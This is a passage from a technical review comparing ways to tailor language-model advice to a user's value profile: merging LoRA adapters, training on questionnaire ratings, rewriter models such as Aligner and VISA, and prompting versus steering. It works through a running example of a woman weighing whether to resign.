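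Conflicting values make this worse. When a scenario sets self-direction against personal security, the same two answers can serve as a training pair for both adapters, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Adding the adapters then combines opposite preferences, and the resulting model may have learned little about either value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that values in tension may partly cancel or interact in unintended ways. Their method limits the risk by combining only the two values that matter most to the user and the question, since few people rank opposite values on the circle equally high. They leave weights for individual values to future work. Their adapters brought answers closer to real users' profiles, but the method gives more control over which values to raise than over how far to raise them.

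In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much merging models reduces performance when their goals conflict. They used DPO to train separate copies of Llama 2 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, then merged them. Reward models scored the answers, and the scores are comparable only within a column.

| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.27 | −0.52 | −3.24 |
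| Trained for helpfulness | 2.37 | −2.56 | −6.53 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −1.62 | 1.12 | −14.39 |
| Trained for honesty | 1.46 | −0.85 | 3.80 |
| Plain merge | 1.28 | −1.38 | 0.68 |
| VC-Soup | 2.62 | 0.11 | 4.44 |

The plain merge is less harmless than the original model, although one of its three ingredients came from harmlessness training.

VC-Soup improves on this by filtering the training pairs. For each pair, it calculates how much better the preferred answer scores on each goal, and keeps the pair only if these gaps are consistent across goals. It measures consistency as the cosine similarity between the list of gaps and a list of ones. A pair with gaps of 1 and 1 scores 1.0 and is kept, while a pair with gaps of 2 and −1 scores 0.32 and is dropped under the 0.7 threshold used in one experiment. Models trained on the filtered pairs have weight updates that point in more similar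 directions, so they interfere less when merged. The scores in the table may overstate the method's benefit, because reward models both filter the pairs and produce the scores, but GPT-4, used as a separate judge, also preferred the method's answers.

The filter suits goals that a developer wants to maximise together. But the woman's profile puts self-direction above security, and the filter would discard the pairs that train a model to put one value above the other. Xu and colleagues report that stricter filtering gave better compromises but a narrower range of them, which reduced control.

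Raising the merge weight on helpfulness steadily increased helpfulness and reduced harmlessness. But the method's weights must add up to 1, so weighting 19 values equally would leave each update with about 5% of its strength. The weights also can't be negative, so no setting could make the model oppose a value.

Adapters trained for ordinary skills show similar interference. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), adding four adapters to Llama 3.1 8B cut its score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 60.3% and on programming problems from 62.8% to 44.5%. With the adapters at half weight, the scores were 70.5% and 56.1%. A search over the individual weights found that the mathematics adapter worked best on a set of mathematics problems at a weight of −0.5. An adapter's weight, including its sign, is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect.

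*HiP-LoRA* (2026) reports that merging ordinary adapters makes performance collapse in some subjects but not in others. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merged adapters made models leak reasoning text, and attributes this to conflicts in the last layers. Testing only the requested values would miss side effects like these.

*LoRA on the Go* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Its method picks the 20 most relevant adapters for each input and weights them by relevance. About 16% of the selected pairs pushed the activations in opposing directions, but performance stayed stable. Choosing adapters for each question probably helps with values as well, but those adapters served different tasks, and no two had been trained to prefer opposite answers.

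### Training on questionnaire answers

Collecting advice for every value takes work. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried a much simpler training signal, a single digit. They have since expanded the study and renamed it *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*.

Nie and colleagues started with 20 values, the refined 19 plus objectivity, and 594 short first-person descriptions of them, such as a sentence about honest communication building trust. Each training prompt asked the model to rate from 1 to 6 how much a description motivates its actions. They recorded each model's usual ratings, changed the ratings for one value to a low number such as 1, and trained a LoRA adapter to reproduce the edited ratings. Another adapter, trained on the unedited ratings, served as the control. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B.

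The training was fairly precise, at least on the questionnaire. On descriptions the models had not seen, ratings of the target value fell by 1.9 to 2.2 points on average, while ratings of the other values moved by only 0.12 to 0.21 points. The later version groups the descriptions into Schwartz's 10 values. There, the target fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, and the others moved by 0.18 in Qwen, 0.31 in Falcon and 0.56 in Llama. The averages for the other values don't show which values moved or in which direction, so we can't tell whether neighbours on the circle fell along with the target.

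To see whether behaviour followed, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most central to it, and with the verdicts that someone strongly or weakly committed to that value would give. Two people checked 290 labels and rated them 4.1 out of 5 for the value and 4.4 for the verdicts. The models then gave probabilities for three verdicts (at fault, not at fault, neutral), and the score is

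$$G = \Delta p_{\text{low}} - \Delta p_{\text{high}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta p_{\text{other}},$$

where $\Delta p_{\text{low}}$ is the change in the probability of the verdict expected from low commitment. One percentage point that moves directly from the high-commitment verdict to the low-commitment one counts twice.

| Value lowered | Posts | Fall in questionnaire rating (Falcon / Llama / Qwen) | Shift in verdicts, $G$ (Falcon / Llama / Qwen) |
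|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 1.8 / 2.4 / 3.0 | +12.5 / +25.6 / +8.7 |
| Stimulation | 13 | 3.3 / 2.2 / 3.3 | +8.9 / +24.8 / +29.5 |
| Hedonism | 20 | 0.0 / 0.6 / 0.3 | +8.1 / +17.9 / +17.3 |
| Achievement | 95 | 3.0 / 3.3 / 2.6 | +13.7 / +19.2 / +39.6 |
| Power | 243 | 1.5 / 1.6 / 1.9 | −0.9 / +7.4 / +5.4 |
| Security | 500 | 2.8 / 3.1 / 3.0 | +10.6 / +12.4 / +60.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | 2.3 / 1.9 / 3.1 | −3.6 / −2.4 / −3.0 |
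| Tradition | 31 | 2.1 / 2.7 / 1.7 | −4.6 / −3.6 / −1.4 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 2.6 / 3.6 / 3.5 | +3.5 / +9.0 / +14.0 |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.2 / 2.7 / 3.3 | +3.6 / +8.2 / +14.6 |
| Average (shifts weighted by posts) | | 2.3 / 2.4 / 2.6 | +5.0 / +10.5 / +18.3 |

Remarkably, training on digits changes moral verdicts, but the average effect is modest. Qwen's +18.3 corresponds to about nine percentage points moving directly from one verdict to the other.

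Changes in the questionnaire ratings poorly predict which verdicts will change. Conformity ratings fell by about two to three points in every model, yet the verdicts moved slightly the wrong way. Hedonism ratings hardly fell, but the verdicts shifted as intended, although on only 20 posts. In Qwen, the ratings for security and self-direction fell by similar amounts, but the verdicts shifted by 60.7 for security and 8.7 for self-direction.

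Each post also tests only the value in its label, so the results don't show whether lowering the model's commitment to security changed its verdicts on posts about loyalty. If low commitment to security usually implies a harsher verdict, a model that simply became harsher towards everyone would appear to have learned to care less about security.

Nie and colleagues also applied DPO and activation steering to the same descriptions. DPO shifted verdicts by an average of +1.2 in Falcon, −3.5 in Llama and +0.3 in Qwen, and the better of two steering variants shifted them by +0.1, +0.9 and +1.2. This is weak evidence against either method. The DPO pairs contrasted short statements for and against a value, whereas Poole and Jahanbakhsh used pairs that contained advice, and training on them did change the model's advice. The steering layer was chosen because it worked best on the questionnaire,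 but the table shows that questionnaire results may be a poor guide to verdicts.

Lowering a value worked better than raising it. When the researchers trained the models to rate a value higher, verdicts shifted in the intended direction by only 0.6 points in Falcon, 3.6 in Llama and 2.1 in Qwen, perhaps because many ratings were already near the top of the scale. Self-direction had some of the larger shifts, at 1.5, 6.5 and 11.9 points, so the woman might get somewhat more support for independence. A user who wanted more weight on security would see almost no shift in Llama and a small shift the wrong way in the other two models.

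### The wording of the descriptions

The first version of the study traces some failures to a mismatch between the training descriptions and the posts. The descriptions of interpersonal conformity concerned manners, such as saying please and smiling at strangers, but the posts that GPT-4o gave this label were about family boundaries and difficult relationships. Verdicts on these posts barely changed in two models and moved in the wrong direction in Qwen. The descriptions of dependability were about keeping promises and helping friends in trouble. Many of the posts with that label were about the same things, and their verdicts moved as intended in all three models. The adapter seems to learn the training sentences, which can't cover everything that a value's name does.

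The later version considers a different explanation, that some values transfer badly because their descriptions express restraint ("follow", "respect", "preserve") rather than action ("choose", "create", "achieve"). Nie and colleagues had a language model rewrite restrained descriptions as things the speaker does, and active ones as things that merely matter to the speaker, while keeping the value the same. Conformity and tradition, the two values that failed in every model, fit this explanation. But restrained wording can't be the only cause, because security produced the largest shift in the table even though the researchers' list of restraint words includes "safe", "secure", "stability" and "protect".

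### Several values at intermediate strengths

Nie and colleagues came closer to training a full profile. They set five or six values at once to chosen ratings, left the rest at each model's own ratings, and had the models play the text adventures in MACHIAVELLI. A profile meant to reduce power-seeking set both kinds of power to 1, achievement to 3, dependability to 4 and concern for all people to 5. It cut Qwen's power-seeking by about a fifth and its harm to other characters by almost half.

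The same profile made Llama slightly more power-seeking, and Falcon hardly changed under any profile. Another profile, meant to reduce moral violations, increased them in Llama from 88.5 to 91.7, on a scale where a random player scores 100. Qwen began with much more power-seeking and harm than the other two, so it had more room to improve. A profile meant to maximise the game score lowered it in both Qwen and Llama, perhaps only because the researchers guessed wrongly about which values win games.

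These profiles included target ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as well as the extremes, but the game scores can't show whether a model trained towards 4 behaves differently from one trained towards 6. To find out whether the model's advice changes in proportion to the rating, someone would have to train the same value at several ratings and measure how strongly the answers express it.

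## Rewriting the finished answer

In the remaining method, a frozen model writes the answer and a second model, the rewriter, changes its emphasis. A developer can replace the first model without retraining the second. The user also gets both versions of the answer and can compare them to see what the value control changed.

### Aligner, a model that corrects answers

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, used a second model to make answers more helpful and less harmful. They collected answers to 27,000 questions and had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators revise them according to fixed principles, keeping any answer that already met them. If $x$ is the question, $y_o$ the original answer and $y_c$ the corrected one, training reduces

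$$-\log \mu(y_c \mid x, y_o),$$

where $\mu$ is the correcting model. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input. Ji and colleagues argue that improving an answer is easier than writing one, so the corrector can be much smaller than the model it corrects. Theirs had 2, 7 or 13 billion weights.

Ji and colleagues trained the corrector to copy answers unchanged before training it to correct them. This warm-up improved the final results and worked best with 10,000 to 50,000 copying examples. The trained corrector adjusted the size of its edits to the quality of the original answer. The team also found a direction in the corrector's activations that controlled edit size. The overlap between the original and corrected text changed almost linearly with the steering coefficient ($R^2$ of about 0.93), so activation steering could in principle set how heavily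 a rewriter edits.

After a single training run, the 7B corrector improved the answers of 11 models. On two sets of safety-related questions, helpfulness rose by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. The gains were uneven, and on one set three models became slightly less helpful.

Aligner moves every answer towards the same standard. To tailor an answer to the woman deciding whether to resign, a rewriter also needs her value profile as input.

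### From an instruction to a target

*VISA*, which shares three authors with *Aligner*, adds the profile, which scores each of Schwartz's 10 values from −1 (opposed) to +1 (strongly supported). Suppose the first model's answer is that the woman should keep her job because her family depends on the income, and she asks for an answer that gives more weight to independence.

1. A translator model reads the question, the answer and her instruction, and predicts a shift $\Delta v$ for each value, such as +1 for self-direction and −0.5 for security.
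2. The value detector scores the original answer, perhaps 0 for self-direction and +1 for security.
3. A program adds the two and cuts off anything beyond the ends of the scale: $v_{\text{target}} = \text{clip}(v_{\text{orig}} + \Delta v,\, -1,\, 1)$. Here the target is +1 for self-direction and +0.5 for security.
4. The rewriter receives the question, the original answer and the target, and writes the new version.

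An instruction therefore sets a change relative to the original answer, so the same instruction produces a different target when the first model writes a bolder answer. The three models work separately, so someone with a questionnaire profile could convert it to the scale from −1 to 1 and supply it as the target without using the translator. With the translator, the detector's errors pass into the target. If the detector gives the original answer +0.5 for security where readers would give it +1, the target will be half a point too low.

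### The 45,442 training examples

The examples come from the Community Alignment dataset. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to compare model answers. They collected 233,319 comparisons, 44% of which include a written explanation of the choice. They had found that 21 leading models gave answers with much the same values, so people with other values had no suitable answer to choose. When a model wrote four answers to a question separately, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security. For the new dataset, they therefore prompted one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values.

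To label the values, the *VISA* team gave a language model the question, the chosen answer, a rejected answer and the person's explanation for the choice. The model scored both answers on each value at −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. It had to treat the explanation as true, so an answer praised as safer had to get a high security score. This ties the labels to human judgement, although one person's reason for liking an answer may not be the value that other readers notice most.

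Each comparison produced two training examples, one with the chosen answer as the text to write and one with the rejected answer. The same chosen answer often appeared in several comparisons, so the researchers could check whether its scores agreed. They discarded the 15% of samples with the least consistent scores, along with pairs whose profiles were almost identical. The remaining 45,442 examples contain 7,452 different profiles.

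About 45% of the changes between the paired answers are only half a point, which should help the rewriter learn mild adjustments. But it had few examples of arguing against a value. The average scores for self-direction and achievement are +0.51 and +0.39, and only about 7% of scores for conformity are negative, even though it is one of the values that answers opposed more often. The paired texts are separate answers to the same question, not edited versions of each other, which affects the comparison with other training methods below.

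### Rewarding the right values and the same content

After two passes of supervised fine-tuning on these examples, the researchers switched to reinforcement learning. The rewriter produces several versions $y$ of an answer, and each receives the reward

$$R(y) = \big[\cos(D(y),\, v_{\text{target}}) + 1\big] + C(y_o, y).$$

The value part runs from 0 to 2 and depends on $D(y)$, the detector's profile of the rewrite. The consistency part $C$ runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a model that tests whether each text entails the other. A rewrite that adds a claim no longer follows from the original, and one that drops a claim no longer entails the original.

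The table applies this to the woman's target of +1 for self-direction and +0.5 for security. Its scores are invented, and it leaves out the other eight values.

| Version | Self-direction, security | Value part | Consistency | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0, +1 | 1.45 | 1.0 | 2.45 | −0.3 |
| Light edit | +0.5, +0.25 | 2.00 | 0.8 | 2.80 | +1.3 |
| Heavier edit | +1, +0.5 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 2.60 | +0.4 |
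| Largely new answer | +1, +0.5 | 2.00 | 0.2 | 2.20 | −1.4 |

The light edit scores best although it expresses both values at half the requested strength. Cosine similarity does not measure strength, and the consistency score is higher for smaller changes, so nothing in this reward trains the rewriter to express the values at full strength.

The advantage column shows how group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method to train a model on mathematics problems. For each input, the model writes a group of outputs, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

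$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes the tokens in outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those in outputs with a negative advantage less likely. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs another model of similar size to estimate how good an output is likely to be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

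To keep one lucky group from changing the model too much, GRPO limits each update. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the output. For each token, training increases

$$\min\big(\rho A_j,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_j\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain. *DeepSeekMath* also uses a penalty to keep the model close to a reference copy.

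*VISA* used groups of eight outputs per prompt, whereas *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses many outputs per prompt because it calculates the advantage entirely by comparing outputs within the group. If none of VISA's eight versions combines the right values with the original content, the model can learn only from the best of those flawed versions.

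### Results against prompted models

The main test compared a trained rewriter based on Qwen3 4B with larger models prompted to do the same rewriting. The simple prompt is an instruction to express the target values, with most of the emphasis on keeping the meaning. The rules prompt is the long prompt written for *VISA*'s own rewriter, and the reasoning prompt adds written reasoning before the rewrite. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

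| Rewriter | Semantic consistency | Cosine similarity to target | L2 distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 4B | 0.873 (0.107) | 0.708 (0.314) | 0.776 (0.305) |
| Untrained Qwen3 4B | 0.234 (0.169) | 0.674 (0.331) | 0.908 (0.283) |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple | 0.841 (0.150) | 0.694 (0.317) | 0.799 (0.301) |
| GPT-4o, simple | 0.783 (0.178) | 0.709 (0.308) | 0.772 (0.288) |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 0.651 (0.182) | 0.746 (0.297) | 0.757 (0.273) |
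| Gemini 3 Pro, simple | 0.613 (0.217) | 0.746 (0.287) | 0.710 (0.255) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rules | 0.493 (0.236) | 0.759 (0.308) | 0.725 (0.266) |

The trained rewriter preserves the most content. GPT-4o with the simple prompt matches values as well as the trained rewriter does, and Gemini 3 Pro matches them better under every prompt.

The standard deviations show how much scores vary from one answer to the next. The trained rewriter beats GPT-4o-mini on consistency by 0.033, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It trails on cosine similarity by about an eighth of a standard deviation against GPT-4o with reasoning and a sixth against Gemini with rules. Differences of this size could be real on average, given enough test cases, but a user would hardly notice them in a single answer. A user probably would notice the gap in consistency between the trained rewriter and Gemini with rules, which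 is about two standard deviations. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a small trained rewriter can keep more of the content than a large prompted one, while doing slightly worse on values.

The cosine scores are harder to interpret because they are so close together. Even the untrained Qwen model, which loses most of the original content, scores 0.674. Many targets probably resemble an ordinary helpful answer, with some support for self-direction and achievement, so almost any sensible text will score fairly well. An unedited copy of the original would have almost perfect consistency and might score nearly as well on values, but *VISA* doesn't report this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.708 comes from rewriting.

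The L2 distance gives a better idea of the remaining error. It uses scores rounded to half points, so a distance of 0.776 corresponds to missing the target by one half-point step on two or three of the ten values. For the woman, the answer might support self-direction mildly instead of strongly, and also mildly support tradition, which she didn't ask for.

### Human evaluation

People preferred the trained rewriter's texts to those of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and other models in 57.0% of 668 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 61%, so the preference was real but small. The paper doesn't explain what people were asked to judge, so they may have preferred the texts for their values, for preserving the content or simply for being better written.

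In a second task, annotators read a question and an answer and marked the one to three most prominent values. The signs of these values matched the target on an average of 7.60 out of 10 values, the highest score of any model tested. But each annotator left at least seven values unmarked. If those count as neutral, much of the agreement could come from values that were absent from both the target and the text. Comparing signs also can't distinguish mild support from strong advocacy.

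### Whether rewriting beats fine-tuning

*VISA* claims in its abstract that its method significantly outperforms standard fine-tuning. The supporting experiment compares GRPO with three other ways to train the *rewriter*: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need the frozen copy. It includes no model fine-tuned to express the target values in its own answers, the approach Poole and Jahanbakhsh used. (A separate experiment on value drift does fine-tune models that answer questions, but on mathematics.) The comparison can therefore support GRPO as a way to train rewriters, but it can't show that rewriting is better than training the values into the weights.

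Ji and colleagues ran such a comparison for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned a 7B model with supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and compared each fine-tuned model's answers with corrected answers from the original model. The corrected answers matched or beat those of the fine-tuned models. *VISA* doesn't include a comparable test for value profiles.

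The experiment favours GRPO even as a test of ways to train rewriters. The table shows results for two of the four models. Joint success is the share of rewrites with an L2 distance below 0.8 and a consistency score above 0.3.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: consistency / L2 / joint success | Qwen3 4B: consistency / L2 / joint success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.419 / 0.816 / 36.7% | 0.512 / 0.898 / 29.2% |
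| Supervised | 0.176 / 0.876 / 8.2% | 0.215 / 0.857 / 12.3% |
| DPO | 0.402 / 0.814 / 34.0% | 0.495 / 0.896 / 29.8% |
| SimPO | 0.410 / 0.813 / 35.1% | 0.491 / 0.892 / 29.9% |
| GRPO | 0.820 / 0.742 / 65.0% | 0.760 / 0.821 / 50.3% |

Supervised training made both models much worse at keeping the content, as their low consistency scores show. Each target text was a separate answer to the question, and Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the candidate answers differ in their values, so the models learned to write a different answer. DPO and SimPO had little effect, which suggests that their training was too weak or that their preference pairs contained little information about the task.

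GRPO was also the only method trained with the consistency score. A fairer test would be to sample several rewrites from the model, rank them by the combined reward, and train DPO on the best and worst as preference pairs. If GRPO still did better, its advantage would come from the algorithm rather than the reward.

Training on the combined reward can improve consistency without changing values. In the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, GRPO raised consistency from 0.783 to 0.848, but the L2 distance from the target values stayed at about 1.08, and joint success rose only from 16.1% to 16.3%. Supervised training reduced the distance to 0.915, but only by sacrificing content.

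The results for Qwen3 4B also differ from those in the main test. The GRPO model scores 0.760 on consistency, compared with 0.873 in the main test, and the untrained model scores 0.512, compared with 0.234. The paper doesn't explain the difference. At 0.760, the trained rewriter would fall behind both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o with the simple prompt, so whether it ranks first depends on which result is typical.

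### The scorer and the thresholds

The reward uses *VISA*'s own detector, but the paper doesn't name the model that measured values in the test. If it was the same detector, the value scores are circular, because the system was tested on the measure it was trained to improve. Any inflation of the scores might be small, since training improved the cosine similarity by only 0.03. The consistency score is more suspect, because it rose from 0.234 to 0.873 and both the reward and the test score came from an entailment model, probably the same one. The human evaluation doesn't settle this, since neither of its described tasks had people judge whether the rewrite kept the original's content.

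*VISA* doesn't name the entailment model either. The model's prompt matches the one for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* almost word for word, so this is probably the model used. Vectara, a software company, recommends calling a text factually consistent if it scores 0.5 or more, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The joint success measure requires only 0.3, so a rewrite that scores between 0.3 and 0.5 can count as a success even though it falls below Vectara's threshold.

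The threshold for values is also lenient. It allows an L2 distance of 0.8, and an error of half a point on two of the ten values gives a distance of only 0.71. A completely neutral answer therefore passes when the target is +0.5 on self-direction, +0.5 on achievement and neutral on everything else. Even with these thresholds, GRPO failed on about a third of the rewrites with Llama 3.1 8B and half with Qwen3 4B.

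### Changing the framing or the recommendation

The rewriter's prompt forbids changing the core advice. In its example, if the original answer recommends buying a particular stock, the rewrite must not recommend a bond instead. The rewriter may describe the purchase as a "smart ambition" for someone who values achievement, or as a "calculated move" for someone who values security. It may also reorder the points, choose different adjectives and give different reasons.

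Suppose the rewriting model has to rewrite the advice that the woman should keep her job. It could say that staying is her own choice, that it keeps her options open and that she can spend her weekends on a project nobody else controls. A detector might well score this highly for self-direction, but the recommendation still puts her family's income above her independence. The rewritten answer could even be worse for her than the original, because it supports advice that doesn't fit her priorities with reasons chosen to appeal to them. In the original, she could at least see that the advice was based on security.

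The case study in *VISA* avoids this difficulty. Someone asks how to prioritise tasks, and the target combines self-direction, conformity and three other values. The trained rewriter scores 0.88 on value similarity and 0.87 on consistency. GPT-4o adds ideas about collective well-being and sustainability and scores 0.03 on consistency. Self-direction and conformity conflict in Schwartz's theory, but advice on organising tasks can praise both because the reader, unlike the woman, doesn't have to choose between them.

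Changing the framing can be enough when the first model doesn't take a side. If its answer gives the cases for going and for staying, the rewriter can put independence first and say more about it without removing anything. How far a rewriter can move the advice depends on the original answer, so a developer could prompt the first model to present both sides whenever values conflict.

The trained rewriter may not always obey the prohibition, because the reward has one consistency score for the whole text and no separate check on the recommendation. Reversing a single sentence in a long answer might lower that score only slightly, and a scorer that relied on shared wording could miss the reversal. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tests for this weakness with opinions that GPT-4o rewrote to reverse the conclusion while keeping nearly all the words. One rewrite turns a demand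 to put renewable energy above everything else into a statement that it should not come first. An entailment model should handle such cases better. Vectara's examples for its model include two sentences with the same words and the roles swapped, but these are far shorter than a page of advice.

The recommendation would be easy to check directly. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) did this for comments on the kind of Reddit posts that Nie and colleagues used to test moral verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote each comment to sound more receptive, and GPT-5.6 Luna checked whether the rewrite still blamed the same party about as strongly. Differences in tone or hedging didn't count. The same check on value rewrites would show how often only the framing had changed. But an unchanged verdict is sometimes the wrong result for value control, because fitting the woman's profile may require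 different advice.

A more useful rewriter would keep the facts, such as her notice period and pension rules, and let the recommendation change. That requires separating facts from judgements, which is often difficult. "Your savings would last eight months" is a fact, but whether eight months is enough depends partly on how much she values security. A good case for leaving may also need facts that weren't in the original answer. The small rewriter would have to supply them, and the design would lose its main advantage, which is that a larger model writes the content.

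### Delay and running cost

A chatbot normally shows its answer as it writes. With a rewriter, the user must wait for the first model to finish and the detector to score its text. If the answer takes ten seconds to write, the user sees nothing for at least ten seconds, and then the rewriter has to produce the whole text again.

Ji and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation of their method and suggest using smaller correctors. A 4B rewriter uses roughly half as much computation per token as an 8B first model, but very little compared with a first model that has several hundred billion weights. Rewriting has a similar advantage in training, because the computation needed depends on the size of the rewriter and not on that of the model it edits. Ji and colleagues estimate that DPO on a 70B model takes about 11 times the training resources of their 7B corrector.

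The results reported in *VISA* may also not hold for long answers. Its reinforcement learning stage limited the input, including the question and the original answer, to 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words. A detailed page of career advice would exceed that limit.

*Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time. The corrector copies or rewrites the first model's latest sentence, and the first model then continues from the corrected text. This should shorten the wait for the first words. The recommendation could also change, because the first model would write it after an opening that already favours independence. But the corrector has to edit that opening before the first model has written the recommendation.

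## Prompting, steering and fine-tuning tested on the same task

Most of the results so far come from studies with different models, questions and scores, so they can't be used to tell which method works best. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested prompting, activation steering and LoRA adapters on the same advice questions for the same users, and scored every answer the same way.

Each user is a real person's questionnaire profile. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative US sample of 959 people and kept 152 profiles, eight for each of the 19 possible top values. Among people with the same top value, they chose profiles that differed as much as possible. This selection covers the range of human priorities well, but the averages give the same weight to a top priority that is probably rare, such as dominance over people, as to a common one, such as caring.

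The 1,501 scenarios cover 132 pairs of conflicting values, with about 12 scenarios per pair. For each pair, about ten scenarios supplied training examples for the steering directions and LoRA adapters, one helped to set the steering strength, and one was used in the test. With 152 profiles and 132 test scenarios, each personalised condition produced 20,064 answers. This design gives steering and LoRA an advantage over prompting, because they learned from scenarios that covered the same conflict as each test question and were written by the same language models, while the prompts used no training examples.

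In every condition, the system prompt told the model to pick a side and answer in two to four sentences, so the results concern short, decisive advice.

### Choosing two values for each question

The full-profile prompt lists all 19 values, but the targeted conditions first narrow the profile down. A language model reads the question and gives each value a relevance score $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. If $u_v$ is the user's score for the value, measured from their own average, the rule computes

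$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

and keeps the two values with the highest results. The table applies this to the woman deciding whether to resign, with invented scores.

| Value | Her score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in action | +1.1 | 1 | +1.1 |
| Caring | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Achievement | +0.9 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Tolerance | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal security | −1.2 | 1 | −1.2 |

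The targets are self-direction and caring. Tolerance matters more to her than caring, but it isn't a target because it isn't relevant to her job. The top-k prompt also names up to two relevant values that she scores below her average, here personal security, and tells the model to prioritize the targets over them. If a question involves no values, the system doesn't intervene. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at two targets because adding more directions weakened the effect of each one and made the text less coherent.

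The rule selects which values to use but discards how much each one matters to the person. The prompt describes the woman as someone who "STRONGLY values" both targets, although one scores +1.1 and the other +0.8. Steering adds both directions at the same strength, and the adapters aren't weighted individually either. This is a problem when the targets conflict. Self-direction favours resigning, while caring might favour staying for her family's sake, and the model isn't given her ranking of the two.

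### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer reflected each value, from 1 to 6. The Spearman correlation compares these ratings with the user's profile. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer's logic from 1 to 5, based on whether the reasons supported the recommendation, came from the facts in the question and dealt with the main trade-off. The judge was told to ignore which side the answer took.

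| Condition | Spearman correlation with profile | Logic score |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.131 | 3.995 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.953 |
| Full-profile prompt | 0.292 | 3.637 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Top-k prompt | 0.372 | 3.811 |
| LoRA | 0.377 | 3.699 |
| Steering + top-k prompt | 0.478 | 3.163 |
| LoRA + top-k prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The top-k prompt and LoRA match the profile about equally well, and the prompt damages the logic slightly less. Steering does worse than either on both measures. Combining steering with the prompt also does worse on both measures than combining LoRA with the prompt. The conditions rank in the same order by Jensen-Shannon divergence as by correlation.

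Even the best condition, LoRA with the prompt, leaves a large gap. It raised the overlap between the user's top value and the answer's from 0.224 without personalisation to only 0.412.

The correlation covers only the values that are relevant to the question, so it can't detect side effects on the others.

In one printed example, a user who ranks achievement and self-direction highly has won a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. However, elderly neighbours depend on the user for medication deliveries, and the user's sister has newborn twins. The model recommended staying at home in the base and demographic-prompt conditions, but favoured the residency in all six conditions with value information.

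Those six answers differed in quality. The steered answer never mentioned the neighbours or the twins, and it warned that the residency might make it harder "to break back into the market with fresh ideas", which hardly makes sense. The answer produced by steering with the prompt added said staying with the residency might mean missing a chance to create something impactful, but then recommended the residency. The LoRA answers were short and clear, and at least acknowledged the existing commitments. The full-profile answer told the user about their emphasis on "power resources", despite an instruction not to name the values.

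### Why the combinations score higher

Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the prompt and the changes inside the model give complementary signals. The figures partly support this, since each method adds something the other doesn't, but their gains overlap. The top-k prompt raises the correlation by 0.241 and LoRA raises it by 0.246. If these gains simply added up, the two together would reach 0.618. They reach 0.522, so about 80% of the summed gain remains. Combining steering with the prompt keeps a similar share.

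This could happen because the prompt specifies which relevant values to put second and can refer to the particular question, and an adapter makes the model more likely to recommend the riskier or less conventional option once it has read the prompt.

A simpler explanation is that combining two methods makes the overall intervention stronger. The main test used a single steering strength and didn't vary the adapters' weight, so we don't know whether a stronger adapter could have reached 0.5 on its own. The fall in the logic score would also fit this explanation. Amplifying the top-k prompt by a numerical factor, as Dong and colleagues did with other prompts, would have been a useful control because it strengthens the intervention without adding a second kind of signal.

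### Why two values beat the whole profile

The top-k prompt beats the full profile by 0.080 (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.090). The usual explanation is dilution, which fits Ghate and colleagues' finding that irrelevant facts about a user worsen reward models' choices.

However, a further test shows that picking the top two values isn't enough. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the sentence about lower-priority values from the top-k prompt, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost exactly the full-profile result of 0.292. (The 0.363 differs slightly from the table because this was a separate, smaller run.) The woman's advice would fit her better if the prompt said that self-direction and caring come before security than if it only said that she values self-direction and caring.

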